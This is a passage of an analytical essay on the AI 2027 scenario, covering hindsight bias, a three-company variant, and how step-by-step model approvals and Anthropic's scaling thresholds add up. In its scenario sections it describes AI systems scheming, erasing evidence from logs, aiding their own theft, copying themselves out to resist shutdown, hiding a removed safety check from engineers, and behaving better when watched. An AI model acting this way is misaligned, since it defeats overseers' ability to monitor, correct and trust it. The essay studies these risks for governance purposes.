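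Students with no report gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates. Students with no report gave a Gurkha victory, which never happened, a 21.3% chance, while those who believed it had happened gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this campaign, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, people gave an outcome a higher chance when it had been reported to them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

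The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew no outcome rated this fact's relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Students who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, presumably because it now explained the result.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates of its probability by 9.2 points on average. In a third, 94 students guessed the probabilities other students had given. Those who knew an outcome were guessing the answers of students who didn't, yet they gave it 8.7 points more than those who knew none. A reader of *AI 2027* does much like this last task when judging the committee.

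Fischhoff calculated that telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose the same held for readers of *AI 2027*. The committee member in the earlier example reasoned correctly from the memo and reached a 36% probability of scheming. A reader who knows that Agent-4 is scheming would tend to think the same memo justified about 52%. That reader would blame the member for missing something that, given the memo, was less likely than not.

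The effect may be smaller for readers of *AI 2027*, because they know its outcome is invented, while Fischhoff's students thought theirs were real. A later experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff suggests that this difference matters. People who learned a scientific result as a fact found it less surprising than people who only considered it as a possibility. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports a successful replication with 608 people.

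The 1975 findings have a weaker replication record than their fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference, and pooling all the comparisons gave only a small effect of 0.12. Evidence from other methods is broader. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, including medical diagnosis and court judgments. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, so the 52% in the example could easily be too high.

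### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor* (1962) strongly influenced this research. Wohlstetter asks how the Japanese attack of December 1941 could surprise a government that was reading top-secret Japanese codes and could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Her answer depends on distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are clues that point to what an adversary is about to do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory clues around them, many of which point somewhere else.

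In a later paper, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Wohlstetter compares people looking back at Pearl Harbor to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily finds the clues. Wohlstetter also noticed that the noise was the first thing to drop out of most histories of the attack, which made the real signals look far clearer than they had been.

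A writer who knows the ending can easily produce the same distortion. *AI 2027* mentions false alarms from OpenBrain's lie detectors and a pile of ignored memos, but it describes in detail only the memo that turns out to be right. To show what October was like for OpenBrain's managers, a writer would have to describe some of the other memos too, perhaps including one about an equally disturbing pattern that turned out to be a software bug.

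In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, described how governments come to be surprised. Some alarms have gone off so often that someone has disconnected them, and people often cannot respond until they are sure the moment has come, by which time it is usually too late. Schelling added that real life, unlike a film, has no background music to announce the climax. *AI 2027* announces its climax to the reader with the words "in retrospect".

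Hindsight is easier for Pearl Harbor than for the race ending, because investigators knew the day of the attack and could work backwards from it. In the race ending, nothing visibly goes wrong for two and a half years after the last chance has passed, and most people looking back from 2029 would remember December 2027 as the month when life began to improve.

### Does writing forwards solve the problem?

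Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that they wrote the scenario forwards, without aiming for a particular ending. Fischhoff's explanation of hindsight bias gives this method some support. He suggests that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it, which hides the ways events could have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns. Authors who write forwards have to consider those other possibilities.

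Only the first draft fully meets that description, though. The team started again many times, so from the second draft on, the writers knew how the previous version had ended, even though they were free to change the ending. Whoever wrote the sentence about December 2027 had also already decided that humans would not regain control in 2028.

Writing AI 2027 in chronological order did not remove its authors' advance knowledge of Agent-4. They had already decided that it was scheming when they wrote the September 2027 warning signs, so they could invent clues that fitted, such as the noise experiment and the probe readings, even without knowing that humanity would die out in 2030. A real safety team would have to guess the AI's goals from odd results. To remove this advantage, one author could decide in secret whether Agent-4 was misaligned, while another wrote the committee's discussion from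 the test results alone.

The objection applies more strongly to the slowdown ending. Its authors wrote it to show a more hopeful outcome, so even in the first draft they knew roughly how the story had to end.

Readers don't benefit much from the forward method either, because the narrator of the finished text has already explained everything. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias in written texts, found that more biased authors write more distorted articles and that reading such an article can increase the reader's bias.

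Having two endings should reduce readers' hindsight bias somewhat. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew a result to explain how the opposite could have happened, their hindsight bias shrank but did not disappear. Seeing the committee vote both ways in *AI 2027* similarly prompts readers to consider how the vote could have gone differently. But Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings, so nothing prompts readers to consider that it might have been aligned. A third ending in which the memo was a false alarm would do so.

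According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it. A disclaimer in *AI 2027* would therefore probably help less than giving readers the memo and the arguments for and against, and asking them to vote before they learn Agent-4's goals.

Still, the hindsight objection counts only against the idea that people would recognise a decisive moment at the time. Fischhoff measured how likely outcomes seemed, and did not test whether particular moments had been decisive. The event in Prague did set off the Thirty Years War, even though nobody in 1618 could have described it that way. Similarly, December 2027 could be the true point of no return in the race ending even if everyone misses it. In *AI 2027*, people evidently do miss the moment, which falls in a cheerful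 holiday season.

Wohlstetter concluded from Pearl Harbor that governments must accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it. The paper that SKMurphy excerpts recommends preparing a more finely graded range of responses, so officials can act on ambiguous information while limiting the damage if they are wrong. In the race ending, an official who waited for proof that Agent-5 was dangerous would not get it until mid-2030.

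## A version of the scenario with three leading US companies

The ten committee members in AI 2027 can decide so much because they oversee the only American company that matters. Harms thinks ideas spread too fast for any company to stay far ahead, and pointed out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. Harms also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are notably different companies, and that a scenario with a single front-runner hides those differences. AI 2027 predicts that the gaps between companies will widen, because the company with the best AI can use it to build the next one.

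In the comments, one author, apparently Kokotajlo, conceded that the race was closer than expected and added that the team's tabletop exercises do not lump the companies together. He thought the race was close because OpenAI had faltered, and he expected one company to pull ahead again as things returned to normal.

A lead matters more when research is faster. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, a rival one month behind would be missing about four years of ordinary progress. An engineer who took a month to change jobs would arrive with ideas long out of date. Harms's argument is therefore strongest for the early part of the story, before AIs do most of the research. After that, a rival would probably have to steal the model to catch up.

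### Two changes to AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a closer race. Steven Veld wrote it during a fellowship at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and published it on 11 January 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates and much of its cast but makes two main changes. First, OpenBrain enters 2027 only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, while China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. Second, Agent-4 fights back when humans try to shut it down. In remarks the AI Futures Project published with the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that AI 2027's slowdown ending has a flaw, because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" once humans decide to turn it off.

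Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive. These changes make the comparison with AI 2027 harder to interpret. When the government acts decisively in the new version, that may be because there are more companies or because it is more competent.

### Three companies and a warning shot

The companies' first important choice is whether to use neuralese, which Alexander thinks dooms alignment. OpenBrain adopts it to make Agent-3, and NeuroMorph quickly follows. Elaris finds that neuralese makes bad behaviour harder to catch, and keeps its AI reasoning in readable text to protect its reputation for reliability. Reasoning in text is less efficient, and by August Elaris is so far behind that it adopts neuralese too, using NeuroMorph's research on reading AIs' internal workings to avoid the problems it found earlier. Elaris's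 refusal could have kept neuralese out of use if it had been the only leading company, but with two rivals the refusal lasts a few months and does not stop anyone else.

Each company must also decide how soon to sell its newest AI. In May, some executives want more time to fix faults, and would rather use computing power for research than for serving customers. Others argue that the first company to market will get the revenue and investment it needs to keep growing, and they win the argument. The new agents can do much of the work in software engineering and other remote jobs, and unemployment jumps.

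A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software for its medication-dispensing systems. Neuro-2 makes the software faster by removing a safety check that was rarely triggered. Weeks later, under heavy load, the system gives extra doses and four intensive-care patients die. The AI's logs show that it identified the risk of an overdose, removed the check anyway, and did not tell the engineers. It did this because its training had rewarded speed and had never included the conditions that caused the overdoses, not because it was plotting against anyone.

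The logs leave little doubt about what happened, which makes this a much clearer warning shot than the memo about Agent-4. In response, NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2, the White House posts more federal staff to all three companies, and Congress requires them to hand over their models for national security tests. Congress also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, but none of these measures makes any company slow down.

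NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. It retrains its AI and starts using the new version, Neuro-3, internally. NeuroMorph can't rule out that the misbehaviour has only become harder to see, but it thinks it has no time to check because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that four deaths would have even this effect. They expected the story to last a day, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to cause such a shift. Veld replied that the public in the scenario is also reacting to job losses and its own experience of powerful AIs, but agreed that people might well not care until it was too late.

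### From the memo to the President's order

Agent-4's warning signs, the researchers' memo and the leak to the *New York Times* occur much as they do in AI 2027, but no Oversight Committee exists yet. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory on its own, under public pressure, whereas in AI 2027 it does so after the slowdown vote. Because of the leak, Elaris and NeuroMorph also go ahead with a merger their chief executives have been discussing since the summer. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, which keeps the name Elaris and makes Elara-3 its only leading model.

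The President then orders the two remaining companies' AIs, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to test each other, with the Department of Energy in charge. In a week they run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to design. This is possible because the race is close, so the two AIs have roughly similar ability. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has only the weaker Agent-3 to check Agent-4.

Elara-3 grows more confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own logs, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's logs. The human scientists find the results ambiguous. The department, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other experts combine their assessments in a report, and the White House concludes that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

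The report also finds that a misaligned AI of this kind could probably protect its goals from any further training. This matters as much as the probability because it rules out the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes in AI 2027, which is to continue work with extra safety training. The White House must therefore either keep Agent-4 or shut it down. It fears losing the race to China but decides that it can't let Agent-4 keep running, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. Elaris may keep using Elara-3 under strict controls, although nobody has ruled out that it is misaligned too.

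In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 after the interrogations have nearly proved the case against it. In this version, the evidence never becomes that clear, but the President acts anyway. An official who read the same report but thought losing the lead to China would be three-quarters as bad as an AI takeover might have kept Agent-4 running.

In one respect, the President's choice is easier than the one AI 2027's committee faces. Elara-3 is not far behind Agent-4, so the United States can shut down its most capable AI and still have a strong one. This is also a result of having several companies in the race.

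### China reads the same report

DeepCent's researchers study the published part of the report and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Most are uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is better aligned than Elara-3, and that America condemned Agent-4 for refusing to serve American dominance. This explanation appeals to Chinese leaders, who already believed that the United States wanted to dominate the world. But the researchers rely heavily on DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, to interpret the results, and Deep-1 is secretly on Agent-4's side. The episode therefore can't show how much American and Chinese experts would have disagreed without a dishonest adviser.

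DeepCent must also decide what to do with Agent-4, because it is already running copies of it. Chinese hackers stole the model in early October, and Agent-4, which was helping to run OpenBrain's security, let them. DeepCent's researchers view Agent-4 favourably, but the company freezes its copies because it worries about sabotage and because Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2, has become nearly as capable with Agent-4's help. DeepCent and the White House disagree about the evidence but take almost the same action, partly because each has another AI it can use instead.

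Neither decision stops Agent-4. Before DeepCent fully shuts it down, Agent-4 copies itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. By the time the President gives the order in late October, it has been in China for weeks. The best chance to contain it came around the end of September, after the memo and before the theft, when OpenBrain could have shut it down without asking anyone. The scenario doesn't describe any meeting where OpenBrain considered this, and nobody there knew a theft was coming.

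In November, Agent-4 publishes itself online and asks the leaders of several dozen countries to run it. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that does, and offers a share of its computing power to those that accept inspections. Its closest allies agree. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. As the danger of war grows over the following weeks, many countries let it aim their drones and missiles.

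### Who could have stopped each step

AI 2027 puts its main decision to one committee. The new version spreads comparable choices across companies and governments, but these actors differ in their power to block a step by refusing.

| Step | Who decides | Could one of them have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the new agents | Each AI company separately | No, a company could hold back only its own AI |
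| Merging Elaris and NeuroMorph | Both companies | Yes, either could |
| Making the AIs test each other | The President | Yes |
| Shutting down Agent-4 in the United States | The President | Yes |
| Freezing Agent-4 in China | DeepCent | Yes |
| Giving Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power | The President | Yes |
| Running Agent-4 after it publishes itself | Several dozen governments separately | No, a government could refuse only for itself |
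| Signing the treaty that ends the crisis | The United States, China and a few others | Probably, if it had enough computing power |

When any one actor can take a step alone, adding actors makes the step harder to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that each actor has an 80% chance of holding back and that they decide independently. The chance that three companies all hold back is then 0.8³, or 51%. For twelve governments, it is 0.8¹², or 7%. But companies in a race do not decide independently, because once one sells a powerful agent, the others have more reason to follow.

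By contrast, a step that needs every company's agreement becomes less likely as the number of companies grows. If Elaris and NeuroMorph each had an independent 80% chance of accepting the merger, the chance of it going through would be 64%. Having more companies therefore makes a joint pause harder to arrange and a dangerous product harder to keep off the market.

The objection about many decision-makers largely holds for the sale of new agents and the spread of Agent-4, because no single person or meeting could have settled either. But with three leading companies, the President decides whether to shut down Agent-4 in the United States, whereas in AI 2027, which has one leading company, ten people vote on it.

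OpenBrain and Elaris each have an AI that accuses the other company's AI of being dangerous. Neither company can settle the dispute, so it goes to the President, who has authority over both. The United States and China have to negotiate because nobody has similar authority over them. Adding American companies to the scenario can therefore move a decision up to the government, while adding countries leaves no single party to make it.

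### Would a crisis put a few people in charge?

A defender of branch points could argue that the number of companies hardly matters, because a serious enough crisis would leave the decision to a few people. The scenario follows this pattern closely. The merger in October reduces three leading American companies to two. In early November the President sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris under the Defense Production Act, which in the story lets the government make private companies pool their resources. The White House also sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. About a month after the leak, the United States has one dominant company and one committee, much as in AI 2027, except that the White House creates the committee after the President has shut Agent-4 down.

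Veld gave a reason to expect this when replying to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog. The scenario's most extreme measures come from the executive branch. The defence department and intelligence agencies tend to be ahead of Congress and the public on such issues, and they inform the White House directly. A President could therefore give a drastic order even if most voters were paying little attention.

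That argument is plausible, but the scenario adds little evidence for it. Veld assumed a more competent government from the start and worked out the plot with people who had written AI 2027. The story also leaves out most of the resistance such measures would meet. OpenBrain loses most of its computing power to a competitor, with no mention of a lawsuit or an objection from Congress.

Kokotajlo thought so much upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, was a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. Veld had tried two other endings that ran into problems, and was surprised by how much this one resembled AI 2027's slowdown ending. Veld did not know whether the resemblance reflected reality or a lack of imagination.

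Some people would also object in principle to concentrating authority. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns about safety measures that reduce competition among AI companies or restrict advanced AI to a favoured few. Officials who shared this concern might refuse to merge the companies even in a crisis, leaving the decisions with several boards.

A commenter on Veld's scenario expected the government to announce that it had shut Agent-4 down but secretly keep it as a cyberweapon. In that case, one small group would still have made the decision, but everyone else would be wrong about what the group had decided.

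The argument about crises also applies mainly within a country. While the President gains control over American AI, Agent-4's release gives dozens of other governments a choice they did not have before. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats until Elara-3 persuades them not to.

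Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 without human supervision. The three AIs agree on how to divide the resources of outer space, with three-quarters going to the two misaligned AIs, and on a new AI that will enforce this bargain and a public arms control treaty. Elara-3 reports the discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal because it seems like the only way forward. A handful of people make the final decision, as the argument about crises predicts, but only after the AIs have worked out the terms.

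The treaty could have failed, in which case the two misaligned AIs would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. Veld considers both success and failure plausible and finds it hard to say which is more likely. The scenario assumes the treaty holds, largely because that outcome was easier to model.

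## How AI companies approve models step by step

When the committee in AI 2027 votes on Agent-4, the AI is already running OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Somebody at the company must have approved that, but the scenario doesn't present the approval as a turning point. Critics who make the objection about small approvals expect most important choices to happen this way. They expect a company to give an AI one more task or permission at a time, each for a reason that makes sense on its own, until the permissions together determine whether humans can still take back control, without anyone having voted on their combined effect.

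### How small steps add up

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials rarely set out all their goals and compare every possible policy. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, choose one, watch the results and adjust. Lindblom defended this habit because someone who moves in small steps can correct a mistake before it grows. His argument holds only if results arrive before the next step and people can still undo the last one.

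Weiss found that officials often make policy without knowing it, unlike the officials Lindblom describes. For *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Weiss interviewed 155 people in senior posts in mental health agencies, and many did not think of themselves as making decisions. One person writes a memo, and another answers an enquiry or edits a draft regulation. Each act rules out a few alternatives, until only one course is left, and nobody remembers choosing it.

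The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a series of small approvals led to the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, starting in 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made similar damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, so following them more strictly would not have saved the crew.

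### Ten approvals at 2% each

Suppose a company refuses any step that adds more than a 5% chance of disaster. Over a year, its managers consider ten steps, such as letting a model edit more of the company's code or run experiments without supervision. Each step adds a 2% chance of disaster, so they approve all ten. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The managers have accepted a total risk of about 18%, even though they followed their rule and estimated the risk of each step correctly.

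A 5% limit on the total would have stopped them at the third step, which raises the cumulative risk from 4.0% to 5.9%. Ten equal steps would fit under that limit only if each added no more than about half a percentage point.

The 18% figure assumes that the ten risks are independent. Suppose instead that the only danger is a 2% chance that the model is secretly scheming, and that a scheming model would be as sure to cause a disaster after the first approval as after the tenth. The total risk would then stay at 2% however many steps the managers approved. If no two of the ten disasters could happen together, the total would be 20%. A manager who objects to adding up the figures therefore needs to explain which risks overlap.

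### Anthropic's thresholds

The AI company Anthropic tried to decide in advance when it would need stronger safeguards. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it committed to introducing a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

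In a post explaining a later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that thresholds would be important moments for the whole industry. When it reached one, it would protect its own models and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Such a threshold would resemble a branch point, because outsiders would know when it had been reached and what the choice was.

Anthropic approached the first threshold in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. It had to consider whether the model could give dangerous help to people trying to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the ASL-3 protections. It had not reached a conclusion about Opus 4 but announced that it would apply the protections anyway. These included more than 100 security controls against theft of the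 model and classifiers that block dangerous answers.

The policy sensibly required the stricter protections both when a model reached the threshold and when Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Anyone who wanted weaker safeguards had to produce the evidence, so ambiguity did not hold up the decision. In AI 2027, by contrast, the concerned researchers have to make the case to the committee for restricting Agent-4.

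But because Anthropic acted as a precaution, it did not get the public moment it had hoped for. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company was treating as if it had. The difference was small for users but large for other companies and governments, because "we have not ruled it out" is a much weaker argument for new rules than a finding of danger.

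Anthropic had also been adjusting the requirements. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might steal a model. The change may have been right, but it shows that a company can meet a standard set in advance partly by revising it, through amendments that each look minor.

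Activating the protections did not guarantee that they stayed on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company may have run that risk without anyone deciding to accept it.

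### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. But it said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's fuller case that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that view.

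On 24 February Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It said this was mainly because capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Lindblom's defence of small steps fails under these conditions because the company takes the next step before it learns the result of the last.

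Anthropic also blamed governments for moving slowly and caring more about competitiveness, and it thought meeting the requirements for higher safety levels alone might be impossible. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

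The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping promises a company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

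These events fit poorly with a simple version of the small-approvals objection. Anthropic kept its trigger when the safeguards were feasible, and it rewrote the policy before reaching a level where they might have been impossible. The rewrite was the clearest decision point in this case. Identifiable people made that large decision on a known date, before any model had forced them to. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes, and the board approves them.

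### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic should "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice their earlier rate, but only if AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

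Anthropic's stated position moved towards this threshold over nine months:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross the earlier version of the threshold, but this is getting harder to rule out |
| 14 August | The company has not met the threshold, but is less confident of this than before |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" it |
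| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met it, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last entry comes from an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The October version of the prospectus had warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In November Anthropic added that it had already failed to notice one.

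Outside experts could not agree on the date either. In August SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic believed it had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company had crossed it by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated that the company's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered later data, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development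 amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also estimated how much research labour must speed up to double the overall rate of progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithmic gains would have to come perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter about equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate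 to ten times.

If that is about right, AI will be doing much of a company's research long before the company reaches a threshold defined by doubled progress. Staff would have handed over coding, experiments and analysis one task at a time, and the company would confirm the change only afterwards, when it measured progress.

Anthropic had also revised the definition a week before the July date that METR considered. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI research tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate the same. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it technically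 has not. The November announcement fits the second prediction better, since Anthropic declared the threshold met before its current models had been shown to meet it.

Meeting the threshold does not require the company to stop. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and obtain an outside review if it redacts important parts of its risk report. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they are containing the risk, while its own measures fall short of theirs. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but the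 threshold did not require it to.

### Approving models for internal use

A public release gives a company a natural moment to ask whether a model is safe, but internal deployment, the company's use of a model in its own work, often does not. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model that Anthropic staff were already using heavily for coding, longer tasks and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory models as part of its standard research process.

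Anthropic checks models before internal use, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on this "pre-internal-deployment review process". The wider assessment comes later, in a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months with the approval of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If staff start using an important new model between reports, the next report must explain how they made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner, within 30 days, if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public.

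The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, which a rule about releases would not cover. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

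The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't give officials a say in whether a company may start using a model.

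### Small approvals in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows the same step-by-step pattern before and after its branch point. Early in the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that most people at first won't let AI agents buy things without asking. Over the next few years the agents become more reliable, and people routinely let them make small purchases. Meanwhile, OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for research before releasing it to the public. The company retrains its models so often that AI 2027 calls the phrase "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer. A rule requiring approval for each finished model would be hard to apply to a model that changes every few weeks.

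Giving Agent-4 control of cybersecurity is a more serious step, although it would look reasonable to anyone comparing Agent-4 with slower human staff. The AI under suspicion would then guard the systems that investigators need to trust. In Veld's version, Agent-4 uses this control to let Chinese hackers steal Agent-4 itself. The committee can still vote in October to restrict Agent-4, but this earlier, less noticeable approval has already made any restriction harder to enforce.

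After the race vote, Agent-5 gains autonomy in steps. The committee gives it more freedom inside OpenBrain as the test results improve. Senior officials then get direct access, and in 2028 the company releases it to the public. The American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AIs can build robots and factories with less regulation. Each step goes well, which makes the next look safer, much as each shuttle's safe return made the next launch look safer to NASA's engineers.

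The comparison with Challenger understates the problem, because Agent-5 behaves better when people are watching and damaged O-rings did not. Suppose a committee member thinks there is a 36% chance that Agent-5 is scheming. If a scheming AI would misbehave visibly after half of all grants, ten grants without visible misbehavior should lower that probability to less than 0.1%. If it would misbehave after only 5% of them, because it is waiting for a better opportunity, the probability should fall only to 25%. Members who disagree about how patient a scheming AI would be could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the eleventh grant from the same record.

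### Can a company turn the steps into a choice?

Every approval is a chance to decide, as a defender of branch points could argue. The person who gave Agent-4 the cybersecurity job could have refused, but would have been answering only a narrow question about who should run security. For the approvals to add up to a real choice, the company has to present them together to someone with the authority to stop.

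With a limit on cumulative risk, the managers in the ten-step example would have to stop at the third step or argue openly for raising the limit. But companies seldom have figures they could add up. Anthropic rates its risks in words, and in August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Nobody can say how many more steps would turn a "low" risk into a high one, so a company that rates risk this way would need some other measure of how much risk it has approved.

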